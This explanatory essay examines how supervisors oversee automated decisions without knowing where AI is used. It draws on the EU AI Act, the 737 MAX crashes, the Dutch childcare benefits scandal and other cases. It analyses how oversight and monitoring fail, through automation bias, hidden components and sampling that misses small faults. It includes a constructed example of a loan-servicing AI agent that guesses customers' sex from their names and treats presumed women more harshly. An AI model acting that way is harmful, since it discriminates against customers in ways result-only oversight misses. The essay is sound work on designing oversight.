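# Supervising automated decisions without knowing where AI is used

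## What a supervisor "over the loop" is asked to do

Human oversight of automated decisions means assigning people to watch a decision-making system and step in when it goes wrong. Welfare offices, banks, hospitals and employers use software in decisions about individuals, and many of the rules for such software rely on a supervisor who oversees the process as a whole rather than each case. That supervisor often does not know which steps the software performs.

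In a hypothetical benefits office, a claim for housing support arrives online. A sorting rule sends it to a fast or slow queue, and a scoring program estimates how likely it is to contain an error. A language model condenses the claimant's forty pages of documents into half a page, and another drafts the decision letter. An official reads the summary, looks at the score and signs. The decision system is the whole chain from web form to signature, including its people and rules. A component is any automated step in that chain, whether or not it uses machine learning.

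The official's manager never opens the claim. Once a month the manager gets a sheet with the number of claims, the days each took, the share refused and the appeals lost. The manager can use it to supervise workload and delay, and to notice if refusals rise by half in March. But the sheet doesn't show whether the rise came from weaker claims, stricter officials, a supplier's change to the score, or summaries that have started to leave out rent arrears. A manager who believes that officials read the forty pages would not think to check the summaries.

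### In, on and over the loop

Policy writers describe these positions in relation to a control loop. A human in the loop must act before each decision takes effect, like an official who signs it. A human on the loop watches a running system and can interrupt it. A human over the loop supervises the system as a whole and can take over or change it. Sources differ on how closely the person over the loop watches, which makes a large difference to the manager.

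The second edition of the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), a voluntary guide from Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, for organisations that deploy AI, uses "over the loop" and "on the loop" for the same role. The role requires close attention. The person monitors the model, takes control when it fails or meets something unexpected, and can adjust its parameters while it runs. The framework's example is a driver using a navigation device. The device plans a route and offers alternatives, and the driver changes the settings in response to congestion without reprogramming the device.

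This is an easy case because the driver, unlike the benefits manager, knows that the device is there, sees its whole output on one screen and finds out within minutes if the road is blocked. The driver's role also looks more like being in the loop than over it, because no route takes effect until the driver picks it.

To help organisations choose a position, PDPC supplies a grid with the severity of harm on one axis and its probability on the other. Its one worked example is an online shop that recommends food. A bad recommendation does little harm because the customer still decides whether to buy, so the shop may leave people out of the loop, however often the recommendations are wrong. Organisations have to assess other cases themselves. They may also consider whether the harm is reversible and whether a person could act in time, which nobody could in high-speed trading.

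ASEAN (2024), the association of Southeast Asian states, kept the scheme in its own guide and filled in more of the grid. It generally recommends a human in the loop where harm is both severe and probable, while minimal-risk systems may run with little intervention. It describes a human over the loop more strictly than Singapore does, as a person in a self-driving car with hands on the wheel and eyes on the road. Both versions of the grid are limited because an organisation can only place a system on them once it knows it has the system.

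Later writers use "over the loop" more loosely. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) distinguish a person on the loop, who handles exceptions as they arise, from a person over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate figures. They think the second role suits periodic audits and the approval of new systems, but warn that the reviewer learns late about drift (a gradual change in how a system performs) and about harm to individuals. The manager with the monthly sheet is over the loop in this sense but falls well short of the 2020 definition.

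The term is used more loosely partly because there are too many decisions for a person to watch each one. Singapore's authority for the information and media industries, IMDA, makes a similar allowance in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which covers AI agents (software that plans and acts over several steps). The framework describes four levels of human involvement, from approving every action to merely observing, perhaps with an audit afterwards. It calls continuous oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale and reserves human approval for significant checkpoints, such as irreversible actions.

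An organisation can employ both kinds of supervisor. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of supervision. In the real-time layer, someone corrects single outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, someone studies performance over many cases and has the system retrained or the work reorganised. In the compliance layer, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one AI-written report while a colleague tracks whether the tool is getting worse. The benefits manager works mostly in the systemic layer.

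### Why a required click is not supervision

*Humanwashing* (2026) goes further and rejects the loop image. A typical definition of "human in the loop" asks only for human input "at some level", which the paper calls too vague to mean much. Adding a person also doesn't guarantee better decisions. The paper cites a survey of over a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

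*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) keeps the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" but replaces the image of a loop with a causal test of whether the process would produce a decision if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is in the loop and is constitutive, meaning part of the decision, which the paper calls a gate. If it would, but the person can prevent, modify or override the decision or change the process itself, the person is on the loop and is corrective, which the paper calls a switch.

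On an older scale of automation, the computer at level 5 carries out a suggestion if a human approves it, while at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it before the computer goes ahead. The scale ranks level 6 as one step higher in machine authority, but Baum and Laux see a different kind of role for the human, because a decision now goes through if the human doesn't respond, instead of being blocked.

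The benefits official who must click "approve" is therefore a gate, however carelessly they click. Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared, consciously monitors the operation, and is in a position to intervene so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. A person can click "approve" without meeting any of these conditions. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts the distinction and concludes that routine approval at a gate provides no oversight. A prepared supervisor who watches the system and rightly leaves it alone is still overseeing it, because they would have intervened if an output had been defective.

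Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, is usually the reason a gate becomes a formality. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), describes it as over-trust in a system that has performed reliably in the past. ASEAN explains that because the output is nearly always right, the reviewer gets used to clicking "approve" and approves the occasional error out of habit.

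One objection is that in many offices only the official who signs has the file open, so if that official does not oversee the software, nobody will. Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles, but they expect problems because someone who has to keep the process moving loses critical distance from it. One of their remedies is an independent overseer at a higher layer. This relies more on the manager, whose distance from the work brings independence but also makes the components hard to see.

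Supervisory roles also differ in timing. A supervisor who watches live can change a decision as it is made, but one who reviews last month's figures can only affect later claims, a role Baum and Laux call asynchronous. In a third role, which they call anticipatory, the supervisor sets limits beforehand and revises them in light of what happens. "Over the loop" in the looser sense covers the asynchronous and anticipatory roles. For instance, a manager might rule that no claim may be rejected until someone has telephoned the claimant, and that rule would apply whatever software the office uses.

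### What Article 14 expects

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which face stricter rules because of what they are used for. The provider, which develops or supplies the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer, which uses the system, must then carry out some of the oversight measures. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III apply from 2 December 2027.

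The European Commission's *Article 14*, as consolidated in July 2026, lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The wording allows them to be sorted by what the overseer needs to know beforehand, though the Act does not sort them this way.

| What the overseer should be able to do | Possible without knowing that the component exists? |
|---|---|
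| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Understanding it, no; odd results may still appear in the totals |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | No |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | No |
| (d) Decide not to use the output, or disregard, override or reverse it | Only by reversing the decision it fed into |
| (e) Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | Only by halting the larger process around it |

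Awareness of automation bias is the clearest case, because an official who thinks a colleague wrote the half-page summary has no reason to guard against trusting a machine. The manager still has abilities (d) and (e) in a crude form. He or she can reopen a refused claim or suspend all decisions for a week, but the suspension also delays every claimant whose case was going well.

Article 14 refers to the people "to whom human oversight is assigned", but nobody can be assigned to oversee a component until someone has recognised it as AI. The Act's other duties, on records and on informing people, may provide some of the information needed to identify such components.

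Baum and Laux read Article 14 as requiring a working switch. They contrast it with the data protection rule on decisions based solely on automated processing, whose wording a perfunctory gate can satisfy. Their reading fits the five abilities well but fits paragraph 5 less neatly, because that paragraph adds a gate. For certain remote biometric identification systems, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement where they consider it disproportionate.

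### Presence, place and weight

A supervisor can be ignorant of a component in three respects, and knowledge of one does not bring the others with it.

Presence is whether the component exists. Suppose that an update to the office's word processor adds a drafting assistant, and officials start using it for refusal letters. Nobody tells the manager because the office did not buy an AI system. Guidance may not cover this case either. PDPC states that its framework is not meant for organisations whose updated off-the-shelf software packages "happen to now incorporate AI".

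Place is the step at which the component acts. The manager may know about the error score and assume that officials consult it after reading the claim. If the sorting rule also uses the score to decide which claims get a slow and careful reading, the score has shaped the outcome before any official sees the claim. This can change the label on the whole arrangement, since Baum and Laux point out that a person's role depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. The official is a gate for the final decision, but there may be no human involved in the choice of queue.

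Weight is how much the component changes the final decision. ASEAN asks whether an output is the sole input to a decision or one of a dozen. That is a fair start, but a reviewer with twelve inputs may still follow only one. The rate at which officials agree with the machine doesn't measure weight either. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials in two offices agree with the score in 95 claims out of 100, so the manager's sheet shows 95 per cent agreement for both. If officials in the first office would have decided 93 of those 95 claims the same way without the score, it changed two outcomes. If officials in the second would have decided only 60 the same way, it changed 35.

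### Two answers to test

One answer is that the manager does not need to know where AI is used. Claimants care about whether decisions are right, prompt and fair between groups, and a supervisor can set those aims and check results against them wherever the software sits. Gaube and colleagues give this view some support. In their definition, they judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer and less severe, and they allow monitoring to work from aggregated behaviour, for example by comparing how groups fare over many decisions. A supervisor can also remedy some problems without changing the software, by retraining officials, changing their instructions or reversing a decision.

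The opposing answer is that supervisors need more than results. Gaube and colleagues also hold that to intervene, a supervisor must understand enough to recognise when action is needed and have enough control to take it. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a manager who is named as responsible for a system they do not understand and cannot change. Appointing such a manager gives the public someone to blame without changing the system.

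Results can also mislead, as a constructed case shows. An AI agent that services loans is never asked about sex, but it guesses customers' sex from their names and proposes harsher treatment for those it takes to be women. In a synthetic log of 6,000 accounts, the agent guesses wrong for 902. Of those, 314 drew an adverse action, though some presumably would have drawn one anyway. An auditor who compares actual men with actual women cannot pick out a man whose account the agent froze because it took him for a woman. To find him, the auditor has to know that the agent guessed his sex.

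A supervisor who watched only results would probably still have noticed some of the gap between actual women and men, because the guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. That might be reason enough to halt the agent, but the supervisor would not know from the results alone which accounts to reopen or what to repair before switching the agent back on.

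## Whether watching results is enough

The benefits manager has limited hours to spend on supervision. One option is to improve the monthly sheet by checking a sample of decisions for errors, counting complaints and running test applications, without asking which software was involved in any decision. The other is to trace the steps inside the decision system and watch some of them separately. The first option takes less time and can start tomorrow, so it makes sense to see how well it works before spending hours on the second.

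### What results can reveal without access to the software

Suppose an experienced official redoes 200 of last month's claims from the original documents. This check can reveal a wrong award whether a tired colleague, an outdated rule or a language model caused it. The supplier can't block the check by calling its software a trade secret, and it also covers tools nobody has declared, such as the drafting assistant that came with a word-processor update. It also avoids arguments over what counts as AI. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (EDPS, 2025), a briefing on human oversight from the EU's data protection supervisor, deliberately covers systems that run on fixed rules as well as those that use AI.

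Complaints can supply facts that the office has lost. If four people write in the same week that the office ignored their rent arrears, the manager has reason to check the summaries, even without knowing that a machine wrote them.

For discrimination, paired test applications are stronger than either. The tester sends in two applications that match in everything except, say, the name, and repeats this many times. In an invented example, an employer receives 500 such pairs and treats both applicants alike in 410. In 60 of the other 90 pairs only the man gets an interview, and in 30 only the woman does. If the name made no difference, the 90 would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would turn up by chance only about twice in a thousand tests. The tester has found discrimination without seeing any code. The loan-servicing agent that guesses customers' sex from their names would fail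 the same test.

Paired tests have limits. A fake benefits claim needs a convincing identity and somebody's permission, and the test only detects the effects of characteristics the tester thought to vary. It also can't show whether a recruiter or a ranking program preferred the men. Still, a supervisor with these three tools can learn a lot without knowing anything about the software.

### How a small component disappears in a large total

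Results work less well when a fault touches few cases. In an invented example, an office makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. Four per cent of the decisions, or 400 a month, pass through a component that the manager doesn't know about. The component then fails, and the error rate in those 400 cases rises from 5 to 25 per cent. That means 100 wrong decisions a month in this group instead of 20. The overall error rate is a weighted average:

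0.96 × 5% + 0.04 × 25% = 4.8% + 1.0% = 5.8%

A manager who checks 200 random decisions will probably miss this rise of 0.8 percentage points. The error rate in a sample that size typically differs from the true rate by about 1.5 points (the standard error, √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200)), which is nearly twice the rise. Suppose the manager investigates whenever a month's sample contains 17 or more errors. That would happen about once in 42 months if nothing had changed, and about once in 13 months after the failure, so the component could run for a year before anyone investigated.

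| What the manager checks | Errors expected before the failure | Errors expected after it |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 decisions | 500 | 580 |
| 200 decisions drawn at random from the 10,000 | 10 | 11.6 |
| 200 decisions drawn from the 400 affected | 10 | 50 |

A larger sample helps, but it has to be very large. For an 80 per cent chance of noticing the rise and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the standard formula gives

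n = [(1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.058 × 0.942)) / 0.008]² ≈ 6,100

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the multipliers for those two probabilities. Even this assumes that the manager knows the old rate was exactly 5 per cent. If the manager has to estimate it from an earlier sample, each of the two samples needs about 12,500 cases, which is more than the office decides in a month.

Someone who knew which 400 cases to look at would need almost no statistics, because a sample of 20 would contain about five errors instead of the expected one.

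The manager can get some of this benefit by breaking the results down. If the component handles only claims from self-employed people, and the sheet has a row for them, the failure will stand out there. But no ordinary row will isolate the failure if the component handles scanned files of more than thirty pages. Adding rows also produces more false alarms. With 40 rows, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in any month, the manager can expect two a month.

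Complaint counts are diluted in the same way. If one wrongly treated claimant in ten complains (another invented figure), the 80 extra errors produce eight extra complaints. The usual monthly total is 50, which would vary by about seven from month to month. The count would show very little, so the manager would have to read the letters.

A large and widespread fault is easier to detect from results alone. If the same failure had hit half of all decisions, the random sample of 200 would have contained about 30 errors instead of 10, and people could have raised the alarm without knowing about the component. EDPS gives a real example on this scale. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Everyone could compare the results with the teachers' predictions, though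 the predictions weren't necessarily right.

The arithmetic also rests on the assumption that a checker can tell a wrong decision from a right one. That is a fair assumption for a miscalculated award, but a doubtful one for a judgement such as whether a rent is reasonable, on which two careful officials might differ in more than 5 per cent of cases. A checker who reads the half-page summary instead of the forty pages will repeat the summary's mistakes and mark them as correct. Checkers also overlook errors, though the office can measure how often by planting known ones. When the office refuses someone, it may never learn what would have happened otherwise.

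### What a bad figure leaves open

Suppose the sample contains 30 errors. Like the refusal rate on the monthly sheet, that figure doesn't show the cause, and switching off the score wouldn't help if the summaries were at fault. If the figure falls back to 10 next month, the fault may have gone, or the office may have received fewer of the claims that trigger it.

The fire at Notre-Dame in April 2019 shows how an alarm that doesn't give a location can delay the response. As Chiodo, Müller and colleagues recount in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), the detection system sent the message "fire" to the monitoring office without the exact location. A guard climbed to the attic of the sacristy next door, then had to come down and climb to the right one. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade. Poor training and a manager who could not be reached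 added to the delay, but the guard would not have had to make the first climb if the message had been more exact.

Results also come late. EDPS considers supervision of a running system the most consequential kind because a person can still step in before an output takes effect.

In the opinion article *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) objects that reviewing outputs deals with effects rather than causes, because designers have already settled what the system optimises, which data it uses and what counts as good performance. In Santoro's hypothetical city, a single platform runs traffic, energy, policing and budgets. It sends more patrols to districts with more recorded incidents, the patrols record more incidents, and the new figures appear to justify the patrols. A supervisor who judged the platform by those figures would be relying on data the platform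 had helped to produce.

The hypothetical only partly supports Santoro's argument, though. The same platform shifts infrastructure spending towards the more successful neighbourhoods, and a city that compared spending by district would see that. Santoro proposes setting limits on a system before it goes into use, mostly through purchasing contracts. One of these limits is an automatic pause when results leave an expected range, which itself requires monitoring outcomes. The contracts would also miss any component that nobody knowingly bought. Santoro makes a good case that results alone don't show what caused them, but a much weaker one that supervisors can do without them.

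### A component that Boeing left out of the pilots' manual

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Their pilots were supervising a flight-control function that Boeing had kept out of the crew manual, so the crashes are some evidence of how much it helps to know that a component exists.

The function was MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing added it because the aircraft's larger engines, in a new position, caused stability problems in some conditions. MCAS moved the stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down when a single angle-of-attack sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, and it could do this repeatedly.

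In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the US regulator, the FAA, to let it remove references to MCAS from the crew's operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps, but it found that Boeing had a motive for keeping pilot training light, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions. Boeing also assumed that pilots would cope with a malfunction. US guidance allows them four seconds to react, but in a simulator in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten and had described the result as "catastrophic".

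The day before the first crash, another Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same fault, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigators. A newly fitted sensor was misreading by 21 degrees, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down. The captain had no information about MCAS, but he saw what the stabiliser was doing and used the cut-out switches to stop it. When he restored the automatic trim, the nose dropped again, so he cut it out a second time and the crew continued the flight by hand.

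Anyone who judged that flight by its result would have called it a success. In the log, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude warnings and a pressure light, but not the runaway stabiliser or the cut-out switches. KNKT attributes these omissions to an incomplete understanding of how the effects were related. The engineer in Jakarta followed a procedure for one of the logged symptoms, and KNKT concluded that neither the altitude procedure nor the airspeed procedure could have fixed the sensor error. A warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have led the engineer to the error. Because of a software mistake, that warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not chosen. The aircraft took off again the next morning and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

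KNKT, quoted in The Independent, found that the lack of information about MCAS in the manuals and training made it hard for the crew to diagnose the problem. But this was one of nine contributing factors, which also included maintenance failures and the crew's handling of the aircraft. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, one investigator said that the crash would not have happened if any of the nine had been absent.

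Pilots then learned about MCAS in stages. On 6 November 2018 Boeing issued a bulletin about uncommanded nose-down movements caused by a wrong sensor reading, and the FAA followed with an emergency directive the next day. Neither document mentioned MCAS, though the FAA had included it in a draft and then deleted it. Boeing described MCAS in a message to its MAX customers on 10 November, after airlines asked.

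Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The previous December, the FAA had estimated that MCAS, if nobody fixed it, could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* describes how a broken sensor again set off a burst of alerts and then repeated nose-down commands.

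Investigators disagree about how much to blame factors other than MCAS. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) names only the activation of MCAS as the probable cause, according to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24. The US accident investigator, the NTSB (2023), objected that the Ethiopian bureau had paid too little attention to human performance. It accepted that MCAS was a factor but thought that the crew's management of the flight and the airline's preparation had also helped cause the crash, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. On either view, sending the airlines a description of MCAS was not enough to prevent the crash.

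The pilots in the first 737 MAX crash had never heard of MCAS, so they could neither rely on it nor distrust it. That crash therefore does not fit well with EDPS's use of the 737 MAX as an example of pilots who relied too much on automation and had come to distrust MCAS. Knowing about MCAS would have made diagnosis easier and might have led to a log entry that the engineer could use, but it could not have fixed a design that depended on one sensor or given the pilots more time.

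Flying is also a poor model for office work in some respects. Pilots feel the effects of a wrong output within seconds, and investigators examine the flight recorders after a crash. When a benefits claim is wrongly refused, it just adds one to the monthly total of refusals. But the benefits manager has days or weeks to act and can usually reopen a decision, so information that would arrive too late in a cockpit may still be useful.

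### How much each arrangement lets a person correct

Knowing about a component is of little use to someone who can't change what it does. Chiodo and colleagues use ideas from the theory of computation to compare human-in-the-loop arrangements by how much influence the person's input can have. They describe the arrangement as an oracle machine, a program that can pause, ask an outside source (the oracle) a question and continue with the answer. In this model the oracle is a person, whose answers need not be correct or even consistent.

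Everything then depends on which questions matter. Chiodo and colleagues call a question a real query if different answers leave different sets of final results possible. A box marked "click to continue" fails this test. The person can also have an emergency stop, which ends the process without a result, but the power to stop doesn't turn a question into a real query. Counting the real queries gives three arrangements:

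| Arrangement | Real queries | Counterpart in the theory | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Total function, which the machine computes alone | Only whether the process finishes |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | Many-one reduction | The final result, once the machine has done its work |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | Turing reduction | The direction of the work at each question |

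A reduction solves one problem using answers to another. In a many-one reduction, the machine makes one query and outputs the answer. In a Turing reduction, it can make many queries, and each may depend on earlier answers. A route planner could work in three ways. It could offer a driver one route to accept or ignore, or several to choose from. It could also start from "I want to visit my sibling", ask about dates, luggage and companions, and then suggest the train.

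How much a person can correct depends on how the supervision is arranged. In trivial monitoring, a person who spots an error can stop the process but cannot correct the error. Chiodo and colleagues place Uber's self-driving test car, which killed a pedestrian in 2018, in this category. The driver knew about the system and could brake or take the wheel, but could not alter its decisions in more complex ways. The car first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before the impact, while the driver was looking down.

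A benefits official who can only send the drafted letter or hold the file is likewise a trivial monitor. Baum and Laux would call the same official a gate. The two labels are compatible because "gate" depends on what happens if the official does nothing, while "trivial monitor" depends on what the official's answer can change. If the official can write in a different award, the arrangement becomes an endpoint action, but the official still can't recover arrears that the summary left out without going back to the forty pages.

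The paper recommends involved interaction where possible, partly because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. But its formal model doesn't cover whether people answer well, and the paper acknowledges that long exchanges bring fatigue and accumulated bias. It also describes a trade-off in which more questions make the process easier to explain but responsibility harder to assign, since each answer changes what the machine does next. The paper calls this trade-off unavoidable but argues for that informally, without proof, and a log of the exchange might reduce the problem in simple cases.

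An arrangement can also fall back to a weaker type without any change to the software. The German company SCHUFA sold credit scores to banks, which made the lending decisions. Formally, each bank performed an endpoint action, but Chiodo and colleagues argue that the banks relied on the scores so heavily that they were only passing on a result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice treated the scoring itself as the automated decision. A bank that accepts everyone above a fixed score and refuses everyone below it is not judging individual cases.

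Unknown components make the classification harder still, because whether a question is a real query depends on the whole process. Chiodo and colleagues show this with a machine that tries to guess the sum of two unknown whole numbers. An answer that the first number is even rules out no sum by itself, but combined with a later answer that the second is even, it rules out every odd sum. The effect of the official's answers can likewise depend on other steps. Suppose the official corrects a claimant's income, but a later sorting rule that nobody has mentioned to the manager uses the uncorrected figure. The correction looks like supervision but changes nothing. To find that out, the manager would have to follow the figure through the remaining steps, or change it in a test claim and see whether the decision changes.

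## How to find the automated steps in one decision

The benefits manager can find many of the office's automated steps by following one finished claim from the web form to the decision letter. The manager sits with each person who handled the claim and asks them to reopen the screens they used. A process manual is a poor substitute because it describes how the work was meant to run and may predate several software updates.

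At each step the manager asks five questions:

1. What arrived?
2. Who or what produced it?
3. What does the next person see?
4. What can that person change?
5. Which cases dropped out before anyone saw them?

The official who signed the claim may say that the half-page summary "comes with the file", which usually means that a component produced it. The manager then works backwards from the summary until they reach the claimant, an outside register or a person who remembers doing the work. Time stamps help when people don't remember, because a person could not summarise forty pages in four seconds. For the fourth question, making a correction in a test claim is more reliable than asking anyone.

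The fifth question needs a count, because a claim that reached a decision letter did not drop out. In an invented example, 1,000 people start a claim in one week, but only 900 claims reach an official. Sixty people give up at a page that doesn't accept a photograph of a tenancy agreement, and a matching rule closes another 40 claims as duplicates. None of these 100 claims appears as a refusal on the monthly sheet.

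Tracing one claim also shows only one route. If a component touches 4 per cent of claims, like the failed component in the earlier example, ten claims picked at random will all miss it about two times in three (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). The manager would have to trace 74 random claims for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. It is quicker to choose unusual claims, such as a very long file or a reopened claim, and one claim from each queue.

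### Four kinds of work that software can take over

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can do for a person into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. An office can therefore say truthfully that officials choose the award, even if software gathered all the information and did most of the analysis behind that choice. A manager who asks only whether a computer makes the decisions will learn who chooses the action, but not how much of the other three functions is automated.

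Components tend to hide in the same few places, and most of them look like ordinary office furniture to the people who use them.

| Component | Main function | What the official notices | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting and queueing | Choosing how much attention a claim gets | Some days bring harder claims | Enter two test claims that differ in one detail and see where they land |
| Data matching | Gathering | An income field that is already full | Ask for the source and date of the figure |
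| Score | Analysing | A number or a coloured flag | List every later step that uses it |
| Default threshold | Choosing | A box that is already ticked | Enter test claims just above and just below the suspected limit |
| Summary | Gathering and analysing | Half a page at the top of the file | Compare it with the original documents |
| Drafted reasons | Carrying out, and sometimes choosing | A letter ready to sign | Check whether the draft existed before the official decided |

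The last row depends on when the language model writes the letter. If the official refuses a claim and then asks the model for a letter, the model only helps to carry out the refusal. If a draft refusal is already waiting when the official opens the file, the draft is also a recommendation, even if the office calls it something else.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax authority's benefits service, Dienst Toeslagen, used a risk classification model on applications for rent and childcare benefit. The model became part of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The scandal brought down the Dutch cabinet in 2021. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) focuses on the model but does not attribute all of the harm to it. Harsh rules, rigid readings of the law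 and ruthless debt recovery also contributed.

The model received new applications and changes to existing ones. The junior finance minister explained in a letter to parliament that it used several indicators to score the risk that an application contained mistakes (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2023). Each month the highest-scoring applications went to officials for manual review. The others skipped this review, though a different check might still select them. In terms of the four functions, the model analysed the applications and chose which to examine, while officials gathered further evidence and chose the award.

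The model never settled anyone's entitlement automatically, and officials could leave the benefit unchanged, raise it, cut it or stop it. But according to Amnesty International, they had no access to the information behind the score, so they could not see why an application had scored highly. They presumably did know that it had been flagged as risky. Parents learned even less, because the authorities often did not answer their questions about which information was wrong or what evidence was missing.

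The benefits service later published its own study of the manual reviews, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The model had selected almost 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit, and officials cut or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. The study looked at 100 childcare claims that officials had stopped after the model selected them. Officials had sent a letter asking for evidence in 92 of these cases and had received no complete reply in 88. They sent a reminder in only six of the 88, although the law required one before they stopped a benefit. The share of benefits cut or stopped may therefore not show how good the model was at finding mistakes, because officials could have stopped a claim for little more than a missing or incomplete reply.

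Accounts differ on what happened to payments during the review. Amnesty International writes that the authorities suspended the benefits of parents the model selected. According to the benefits service, new applicants had to wait, but existing recipients kept receiving their old amount until the review ended.

After a review, an official could mark a person for "different handling", which sent every later application or change from that person straight to manual review. Officials did this in 233 of the 600 childcare files that the study sampled from the model's selections, so one official's judgement often became an automatic sorting rule. Of the roughly 26,000 childcare applications that the model selected, 3,085 ended with a label for intent or gross negligence, and applicants with that label could be refused a personal repayment plan. For some periods, any debt above a certain amount triggered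 the label directly. Because this default threshold applied after the official's decision, a trace ending at that decision would have missed it. The junior minister's letter leaves open whether the labels resulted from the model's selections.

Asking the organisation would not have been enough to understand the model either. The tax authority said in July 2017 that it did not use nationality to pick childcare benefit applicants for extra checks, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. In April 2019 the director of the benefits service conceded that the tax authority's statements had been wrong or incomplete. One of the model's indicators did use nationality. The regulator judged this unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the finance minister €2.75 million,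 partly for this indicator.

Reading the files would not have revealed the indicator either. Staff who went through 2,400 of them for the 2024 study found no reference to nationality, and the benefits service concluded that nationality had played no part in the manual handling. That may well be true, but for at least two and a half years nationality had helped determine which childcare files reached an official at all. A trace therefore has to start with the steps that come before any official sees the file.

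It has to follow the score as well as the case. In April 2022 the benefits service found that it had reused the scores to screen tips about organised fraud and to choose addresses for joint inspections with other agencies. The accountancy firm PwC later largely confirmed this, according to a summary of its findings by the Staatssecretaris van Financiën. In ten inspection projects the service had picked 107 addresses at least partly because of the scores, and for 56 of those the score was the only reason. PwC also found that the service's data team had given scores to colleagues on request. Nobody recorded these requests, so PwC could not reconstruct them, though it found no sign that scores had left the service.

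### Advice to police officers and immigration staff

The Dutch model ran before an official opened the file, whereas Durham Constabulary, an English police force, used its tool at the point of decision. From 2017 its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) classed people as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending, and officers then decided between custody and rehabilitation. This system is easy to trace because the officer sees the classification, knows that a tool produced it and can overrule it. It is clear that a tool was used and at which step, but not how much it influenced the officer's decision.

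EDPS treats HART as a classic case of automation bias, because officers frequently followed the tool and observers noted that its scores guided whether the police charged a suspect or released them to a rehabilitation programme. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an officer and a program that both look at a long criminal record may reach the same view independently. EDPS's practical advice doesn't depend on whether HART shows automation bias. It says that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should supervise the system as if it were running on its own. This is a sensible default when nobody has measured how much a system influences the decision, and it fits the EU court's treatment of SCHUFA's credit scores as automated decisions in their own right.

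The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) falls somewhere between the two. The Home Office described it to the UK's information regulator, the ICO, which was ruling on a freedom-of-information request (*Decision notice*, 2024). IPIC applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends which action staff should consider next. Managers can narrow the pool of cases, and IPIC lists the results in order of priority. Staff accept or reject each recommendation, and an accepted one takes effect only when they also enter it in the main casework system. The Home Office says it sets no acceptance targets, and the ICO agreed that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool.

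That may be right about the recommendations, but it overlooks the order of the list. The Home Office refused to publish the criteria because people could use them to make their cases "extremely low priority" and escape enforcement. If a low place on the list can keep someone out of enforcement altogether, then the ordering decides some cases without any member of staff having to accept or reject it. The fifth question, about cases that drop out before anyone sees them, applies here too. The people who drop out benefit, as the Dutch applicants with low scores did, while those at the top of the list bear the consequences.

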